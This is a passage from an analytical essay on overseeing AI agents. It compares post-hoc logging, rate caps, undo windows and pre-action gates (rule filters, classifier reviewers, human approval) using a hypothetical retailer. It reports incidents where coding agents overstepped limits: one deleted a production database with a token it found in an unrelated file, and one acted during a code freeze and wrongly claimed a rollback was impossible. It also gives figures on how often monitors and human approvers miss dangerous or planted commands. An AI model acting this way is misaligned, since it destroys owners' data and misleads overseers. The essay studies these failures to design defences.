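For an agent, *P* is the time it needs to do the harm. Copying 50,000 customer records at 20 a second takes about 42 minutes, so an engineer who stops the agent after seven minutes prevents most of them from being copied. Deleting the whole database may take a single tool call. In that case, no monitor that reads the log afterwards can meet the condition, because the harm is complete before there is an entry to read.

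Even in the slower case, the agent has copied thousands of records by the time the engineer stops it. Harm that builds up gradually totals roughly *r* × (*D* + *R*), where *r* is the rate at which the agent acts, unless there is nothing left to harm before then.

### Twenty records a second

Suppose the retailer's agent misreads an instruction and starts overwriting delivery addresses at 20 records a second. A monitor raises an alert after five minutes, and an engineer cuts off the agent two minutes later. In those seven minutes, the agent alters 8,400 records. An employee making the same mistake by hand, at one record every ten seconds, would alter 42 in the same time.

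| | Rate | Altered in 7 minutes | Altered in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | One every 10 seconds | 42 | 4,320 |
| Agent with a rate cap | 1 a second | 420 | 43,200 |
| Agent without a cap | 20 a second | 8,400 | 864,000 |

The last column applies if the retailer has no live monitor and someone reviews the log every 12 hours. It gives the worst case, where the mistake begins just after a review. If the mistake begins at a random time, the average wait is six hours, during which the uncapped agent alters 432,000 records.

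To limit the agent to the employee's 42 records, the retailer would have to detect the mistake and stop it within 2.1 seconds. A review schedule that worked well for staff may therefore be far too slow for an agent, even if the agent makes mistakes no more often.

Twenty records a second isn't an extreme rate. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted files at what works out to about 466 a second. At that rate, an agent could delete almost 196,000 files in seven minutes.

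A cap of one record a second cuts the number of records altered in seven minutes from 8,400 to 420, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, since twenty copies that each alter one record a second do as much damage as one uncapped agent. It also slows legitimate work: updating 100,000 prices would take about 28 hours with the cap and 83 minutes without it, so the retailer might want different caps for different tools.

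The retailer could also cap the total, for instance by requiring a person's approval after every 500 records. The agent could then alter at most 500 records before someone could intervene, however slow the monitor was. Neither cap would help much if the agent could delete the database in one call, because one call is within almost any limit on calls.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Several companies have lost databases in roughly this way. One is PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

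The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When its credentials didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request took nine seconds and deleted both the live data and the backups stored on the same volume.

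Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Both agree that this token gave far more access than the job required.

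The record of the deletion was detailed. Crane could publish the exact command, including the volume's identifier, and the agent wrote a list of the rules it had broken. People also noticed the deletion quickly, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive about it within ten minutes. But more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

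Railway eventually recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The data came from separate disaster backups that Railway keeps off site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. A more detailed action log wouldn't have replaced those copies. By the time Railway restored the data, car rental firms had spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see, and the recovery didn't undo that.

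On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send it requests. The customer asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, although customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it.

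### A backup that would not open

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (written as alexeyondata), gives a timeline of the incident. He had let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything it manages, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer.

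Because the file was missing, Terraform behaved as if none of his infrastructure existed and began creating duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected five or six new items and saw a plan for about a hundred. He had turned off the permission checks, so the agent was already carrying out the plan while he tried to make sense of it. He stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates.

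He then copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now covered the real infrastructure, and the agent proposed using Terraform to destroy everything on the list. Grigorev saw the proposal and let it go ahead, thinking it covered only the duplicates. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. He was watching, but he only realised what the command had done when the website stopped loading.

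The event log at his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), showed a backup from 2 a.m. that day. When Grigorev clicked on the entry, nothing opened, because deleting the database had also deleted the backups. The log correctly recorded the backup, but he could no longer restore it himself. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

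Grigorev now runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automatic job restores a copy of the database every night and checks that the copy is readable. The retailer should do something similar before it counts on recovery, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

### When the agent is wrong about the damage

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data anyway and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every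 version of the database. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data.

A rollback can also erase things that people want to keep. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback feature reverses later edits by both the user and the agent, along with database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. A rollback may therefore remove some of the evidence about an incident unless investigators first copy the records elsewhere.

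Recovery doesn't always succeed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season, which kept the show from airing. People write about the worst incidents, so these cases can't show how often agents destroy data, but an owner in such a case can know exactly what happened within minutes and still wait a day or more to find out whether the data can be recovered.

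### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, when they let ordinary software send orders to exchanges faster than people could follow. The best-documented failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

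In July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function split large orders into small ones. It originally stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that tracked this and didn't retest the rest of the function.

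On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's own systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to investigate. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. By Schwartau's condition, there was probably enough time to prevent the loss if someone had opened them.

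When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring program showed trades only after they had happened and couldn't stop new ones. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because those servers started sending bad orders too. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect the system.

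Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady pace, it would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would probably have prevented almost all of the loss.

US rules already required such a stop. The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also be designed to prevent erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

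The SEC also objected to where Knight had put its checks. Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the router could then turn one order into thousands. Knight needed a check just before the orders left for the market. Similarly, the retailer should check the tool calls its agent makes, because an agent with a sensible plan may still issue the same refund 500 times.

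The rule's limits can be adapted quite easily to refunds. The retailer could block any refund larger than the price of the order, any second refund for the same item, and all further refunds once the hour's total passes a set amount. The block on second refunds would also stop the agent from paying a customer twice because of a lost reply.

The precedent has limits. The rule was already in force when Knight lost its money, so requiring checks doesn't help if a firm fails to carry them out. Orders are also mostly numbers, which software can compare with a threshold. But an email that reveals a customer's address may be of normal length and go to one recipient, so a limit on length or number of recipients wouldn't catch it.

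### How many actions are irreversible?

A late audit can still be useful if the retailer can reverse what the agent did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. That seems to support logging, since it suggests people could correct more than 99% of actions afterwards.

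To make the estimate, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Claude classified each call after reading it in context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. Claude also judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The 0.8% figure therefore mostly reflects agents that already had safeguards, and companies that removed them might see a different figure.

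Anthropic validated the classifications against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons couldn't inspect the customers' data by hand. It also couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, coding jobs with long series of file edits count for more than short jobs that end in a payment or an email.

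The share of actions that are hard to undo could be much higher for the retailer. Its agent takes four steps to deal with the broken lamp. One is sending an email, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action, and another is issuing a refund, which may also be irreversible. So a quarter or half of the agent's actions on this job are hard to undo.

At a rate of 0.8%, a retailer whose agents make a million tool calls a day would take about 8,000 irreversible actions daily. Most would be emails that were fine to send, but the retailer couldn't recall the bad ones after an audit. Because Anthropic assessed each call separately, the estimate also doesn't capture harm that builds up over many calls. An overwritten address is easy to correct if the old one is in the log, but correcting 864,000 of them is a large project, especially once some of the parcels have shipped.

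### How long an undo lasts

Some actions are reversible only for a while. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. Abdelwahab summarises the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The change raised *P* in the timing condition from a few seconds to 48 hours.

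A customer who reviews the agent's log daily can meet that deadline, but a weekly review is often too late. Even a weekend can be too long. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the undo period ended 16 hours earlier. The retailer therefore has to compare each undo period with its slowest response, including holidays.

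Waiting also makes a repair harder, even when one is still possible. If the retailer restores last night's copy of the database, it removes the agent's errors along with every genuine order placed since. PocketOS had this problem after restoring its three-month-old backup. Some newer customers were missing from its database, but the payment company was still billing them, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

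*When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026), a practitioner's post on the blog tianpan.co, gives another example. When an agent overwrites a field in a customer record, the old value may no longer be in the record, and other systems may already have used the new one to assign sales territories or sort customers into groups. Restoring the field doesn't correct those systems. The post recommends labelling every tool by how reversible its actions are, and putting the label in the tool's definition rather than in a comment in a manual.

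### Undo and damage confinement

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case for checking an agent's work afterwards in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to judge code or a proposed action in advance. Their system, GoEx, runs an agent's actions and offers two protections, "undo" and "damage confinement".

GoEx pairs each request to an outside service with an action that reverses it, such as deleting a chat message after sending it. Developers can supply the reversal. Otherwise a language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether it worked for use next time. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee and describe it as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but a single error could lose the retailer's order history.

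GoEx offers two ways to undo changes to a database. In the first, a model writes a command to reverse the change, and GoEx tests both the change and the reversal on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working, but the reversal may fail on the real data. The second uses a transaction, a standard database feature that groups changes and makes them permanent only when someone commits them. A user can inspect the result, then commit or cancel it. Cancelling is guaranteed to undo the changes, but the transaction slows the system and may make other users wait. It is also a gate, because a person must accept the changes before they become permanent.

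GoEx can undo an agent's changes to files with Git, a program that stores earlier versions. Git only tracks files inside a chosen folder, so the undo again depends on limiting the agent's access, and GoEx restricts the agent to that folder.

Patil and colleagues explain that whether an action can be undone often depends on how much control the user has over the system it affects. Someone with full control of a database can restore an earlier version. A user of an email service has less control, although GoEx could keep a local copy of an email before deleting it. Once an email has been sent, the sender can't reliably get it back. For such actions, GoEx falls back on damage confinement, which in practice means restricting permissions. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them. So even GoEx, which is built around checking actions afterwards, relies on limiting access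 where it can't offer an undo.

Their paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the undo works in practice. But the point about control explains why some of the retailer's most ordinary actions are so difficult to reverse:

- *Disclosure.* If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can delete its own copy of the email but not the stranger's. The stranger may also have read the address or passed it on.
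- *Payments.* If the agent refunds $400 for a $40 lamp, the retailer can ask for the extra $360 back. That is a new transaction, which may need the customer's cooperation, and the customer may already have spent the money.
- *Messages.* If the agent wrongly promises a replacement lamp, a second email can correct the first but can't stop the customer from having relied on it. As tianpan.co points out, nobody can undo a late-night alert that has already woken a director.

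The retailer can sometimes make these actions briefly reversible by delaying them. Suppose it holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, and its monitor and engineer need seven minutes to spot a leak and stop it. The protection time is then longer than the response time, so the retailer can cancel the emails before any leave. If the engineer doesn't arrive until 09:00, a ten-minute hold won't help unless the monitor can freeze the queue by itself. Customers would barely notice the delay on an apology for a broken lamp, but they might notice it on a login code.

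## What can a check before each action do, and what does it cost?

A ten-minute hold on outgoing email gives the retailer's monitor time to notice a leak. A gate holds each email until it passes a check, so stopping a leak doesn't depend on anyone noticing it in time. But every harmless email has to pass the same check, and the gate will stop some of them by mistake.

### One refund at the gate

Suppose that at 02:10 the agent tries to refund $400 for the $40 lamp.

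1. The gate intercepts the tool call. The request goes to the gate instead of the payment service, and the agent waits.
2. The gate reads the arguments, which are order 5512 and $400.
3. It applies the retailer's policy. It looks up the order, finds a price of $40, and compares the two amounts.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. Here it blocks the refund and tells the agent why, so the agent can check the price and ask for $40 instead.
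5. It records the call, the rule it applied and the decision.

Because the gate writes this record, auditors don't have to rely on the agent's own account. Nian and colleagues argue that only a check at run time can both observe a live action and create protected evidence of it. They don't think such a check replaces later audits. A gate handles only the actions that reach it, whereas an auditor can combine records from several systems.

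Fixed rules, models and people differ a good deal in how quickly they make that decision and in what they miss.

### Fixed rules

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that works mostly by fixed rules and fits 14 common frameworks for building agents. The gate extracts all the text from a call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns that suggest an attack or a leak, and then applies any policies the organisation has written. If there is too much text to read in full, it treats the call as suspicious. Risky calls go to a person, and the agent pauses until that person decides.

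Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so nobody would notice the delay. A paper by Nian and colleagues gives the same 8.3 milliseconds, but it shares authors with the Aegis paper and reports the same measurement.

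The test on 48 attacks shows that such a gate is feasible, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks the gate would stop in a business. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from techniques that security researchers had already documented, and most fall into the categories that the 22 patterns cover. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would stop all 48 about one time in 20. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

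The six mistakes show a typical weakness of fixed rules. All were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, as a search for orders from Leeds or York might have. Aegis has a pattern for attacks that use "or" in a similar way. An organisation can make an exception for a particular tool, but someone has to find out that the tool needs one. At a million tool calls a day, a 1.2% error rate would mean 12,000 wrongly stopped calls.

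None of the general patterns would catch the $400 refund, because nothing in the request looks like an attack. The retailer has to add its own price rule, but it can't write a similar rule to catch an apology that promises too much.

### Models that judge the context

Coding agents now often use a second model to check actions before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review and reverse such edits. Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations.

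The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons more carefully about the same material and can overrule it. In Anthropic's original tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had blocked, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases.

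OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking. A separate reviewer model judges its requests to do anything outside the sandbox, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the reviewer also reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, which Anthropic's classifier doesn't.

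Cursor, another coding tool, has a feature with the same name. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its reviewer can open files before it decides, because nobody can tell what a script does from a command like "run this script".

| Gate | Dangerous actions it missed | Actions it stopped in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, original tests | 17% of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 harmless tool calls |
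| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 planted commands; 7% of synthetic attacks | Not given |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Cursor Auto-review | Not given | About 4% of the actions it reviewed |

The companies used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank the products. For Codex and Cursor, the last column also includes both actions stopped by mistake and actions stopped correctly. Cursor's reviewer leads to an interruption for the user in about 7% of chats. That figure measures only convenience, since a gate that allowed every action would interrupt nobody.

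The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the losses from each rewording outweighed the gains.

The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known cases.

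In one of Anthropic's examples from its own staff's work, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped the agent because the role went far beyond the request.

Auto mode's benefit against prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. OpenAI's Auto-review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, so the current figure may differ.

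A false alarm from one of these gates takes less of people's time than one from a monitor, because the gate can send the action back to the agent instead of to a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. In 4 of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user. If the retailer's million daily tool calls followed the same pattern, people would have to answer 300 questions a day instead of reviewing 72,000 actions. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work instead of 6,000.

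### When the command doesn't show the effect

A command's text may reveal very little about what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only the temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the list of what to delete is in a separate file. A check that reads only the command gets the same text in both cases.

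Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network, and executes the command. A model then reads a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to outside servers. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

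Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, but its reviewer blocked 61.8% of them when it didn't have the report of effects.

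The test favours Caper because Wu and colleagues built it around hidden effects and used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's as the classifier in auto mode. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the gap was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no gate, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

Another system shows the agent its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any bad ones. In the tasks with hidden effects, 35.3% of runs with this system still ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper acted as the gate in the same coding program.

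Caper's median delay was 3.2 seconds per command, mostly because a model has to read the report. The model calls cost about $0.019 per task, or $1,900 for 100,000 tasks. That seems affordable for scripts, but the wait wouldn't be worthwhile for most of the retailer's lookups.

The retailer could test a script on a copy of its database, and a report that the script had removed three tables would be hard to misread. But the approved script would then have to run again on the live database, where it might behave differently. A test also can't show what happens after a refund or an email is sent. It can show only the amount or the recipient, which a simpler gate could read from the tool call.

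### People who approve everything

Human approval becomes a weaker check when people are asked to approve many actions, because they soon stop reading them. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in those from August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

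An experiment that Anthropic reports is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

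Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that it would still have let 11% through. Adding a human reviewer would hardly have helped, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a manager responsible for the retailer's money. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

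Frequent prompts can also lead people to bypass the checks. Almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most customers, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

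As users gain experience, they let agents act without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The share of work steps in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, when something seems unusual.

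These users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may well be a better use of their attention, although the figures don't show whether it prevents more harm. It also requires somebody to be watching, which a developer can do while an agent edits files, but nobody is watching the retailer's agent at 02:10.

People appear to examine larger decisions more critically. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Still, a manager who sees ten unusual refunds a day, each beside the price of the order, is more likely to notice the $400 lamp than one who approves 4,000 refunds.

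### Rules that no gate can enforce exactly

Even a gate that checks every action cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping that program just before a violation. He assumed that the gate has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or might have done instead.

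Let σ be a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and let *P*(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. A gate can enforce the rule only if it meets these conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs that might have happened.
- If *P*(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. In other words, nothing the agent does later can make up for a violation.
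- If *P*(σ) is false, then *P*(σ[..*i*]) is already false for some number *i*, where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps. Every violation therefore shows at a definite step.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Roughly, according to Basin et al. (2012), the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad happens at any point in a run that does.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The gate starts in a state called "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on blocks any attempt to send. The gate needs to store only its current state, so it can enforce a rule about a sequence of actions without rereading the log.

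Suppose the retailer lets its agent tell staff about sales totals but not about any one customer's spending. A clerk asks for the total spent by the 41 customers in a village, which is $8,200, and then for the total spent by the 40 of them who have bought more than once, which is $7,900. The agent is allowed to read the orders behind both totals. But if the clerk knows that a neighbour has bought only once, the clerk can subtract one total from the other and learn that the neighbour spent $300.

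A gate that checks each request alone will allow both. A gate that keeps a record of earlier requests could refuse to give a total for any group that differs from an earlier one by fewer than five customers. It can enforce this rule because a specific request, the second, breaks it. But the retailer wanted a different rule, and this one will block some harmless questions and can't account for everything the clerk already knows.

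Schneider shows that this difficulty is general. Whether a run reveals something depends on what would have happened in other runs. If the agent tells a stranger that it can't deliver a parcel by Friday, this reveals something about the customer's address only if the agent would have answered differently for another address. The gate can check only the current run. Gates meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which causes false alarms. A model can estimate what an answer reveals, but the retailer can't be certain that the estimate is right.

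Gates also can't make an agent act. They can't enforce "every valid complaint eventually gets a refund", because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still do so. A 14-day deadline would show when the rule had been broken, but blocking the agent's tool calls can't get the refund paid on time. The retailer needs somebody to look through the records for unresolved complaints.

Even an enforceable rule works in practice only if the gate receives every relevant step, the agent can't alter the gate, and the gate can stop the agent. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and a rule about sending has to cover them all. At the retailer, a check on the refund tool doesn't stop a script that writes refunds straight into the database. Similarly, Aegis doesn't cover calls that an agent makes outside the software Aegis monitors.

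### Why the agent opened a record

Privacy rules often depend on purpose. The retailer might allow its agent to open a customer's record to resolve a complaint but not for marketing, although the tool call is the same. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. An auditor reviewing the action afterward can often see enough to judge whether it did.

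They give the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's record and X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. The aim might be a diagnosis, which the rules allow, or profit. If the X-ray already showed the problem, the referral added nothing to the diagnosis. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice couldn't have used it.

Tschantz and colleagues describe the case as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The auditor lists its possible states, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each new state. The auditor also scores how well each action serves the purpose. The best plans maximise the expected value of Σ γ*ⁱ*ρ*ᵢ*, where ρ*ᵢ* is the score at step *i* and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If no best plan for any permitted purpose includes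 what the physician did, the physician broke the rule.

They also exclude redundant steps. Suppose the retailer's agent opens a neighbour's record while dealing with the lamp. When the agent makes the request, the gate can't determine how the agent will use the record. The next day, an auditor might find from the log that the agent used it to discover that the courier had left the lamp next door. Or the auditor might find that the agent already had the lamp's location and could have reached the same result without opening the record.

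Such an audit can prove a violation but can't prove compliance, because the same actions may serve both a permitted purpose and a forbidden one. It also assumes that the person under audit plans rationally. An AI agent may open a record it doesn't need because it planned poorly, so an unnecessary step is weaker evidence of a bad purpose in an agent than in a physician.

The gate can still do part of this work by checking the complaint number on each request, and a model can judge whether the request fits what the user asked for. The retailer can more safely leave the rest to a later audit if a gate also controls the emails, because an agent that reads a record unnecessarily does less harm when it can't pass the information on.

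### When the gate itself fails

The retailer has to decide in advance what happens if the gate crashes or the manager who has to approve a refund is asleep. The gate can fail closed, which blocks every action until it recovers, or fail open, which lets every action through unchecked.

At a million tool calls a day, about 42,000 calls arrive during a one-hour outage of the gate. If the gate fails closed, customers wait, and the agent may leave jobs half done, with a refund paid but no email sent. If it fails open and ten calls in a million are harmful, there is about a 34% chance that at least one harmful call gets through in that hour. This estimate assumes that outages and harmful calls are independent, which isn't always true. An agent stuck in a loop could overload the gate with thousands of refunds and so cause the outage that lets them through.

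The retailer can choose differently for each tool. During an outage, it might let order lookups continue but make refunds wait. It would mark the lookups in the log so that auditors read those entries first.

Human approval needs a time limit too. Aegis checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. If the retailer has no manager on duty between 02:10 and 09:00, every refund that needs approval during those hours will time out. If a timeout counted as approval, the $100 rule would apply only while a manager was on duty.

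The agent also needs to know why an action didn't go through. OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a refusal, the agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the action again.

A gate also needs a limit on repeated refusals, because an agent that is refused again and again may be confused or under an outsider's influence. Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available to ask, it ends the process instead.

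A session limit like that could shut down the retailer's agent when it has done nothing wrong. At a false block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 5,000 checked calls in one session will get about twenty false blocks, enough to shut it down. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, so scattered mistakes don't add up over a long session.

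## Is broad access with full logs as safe as narrow access?

Gates take work to build, and they stop some harmless actions. The retailer might do without them, give its agent the whole role of an operations clerk, and rely on a complete log, and there are better reasons for this than convenience.

### The case for broad access

Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended task will need. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that turn a goal into a plan, choose tools as they go, and revise their actions over a long job. An agent looking into the broken lamp might discover that the courier had dropped a whole pallet. It would then need the delivery records, the supplier's emails and the orders of forty other customers, which nobody would have thought to include in the permissions for a lamp complaint.

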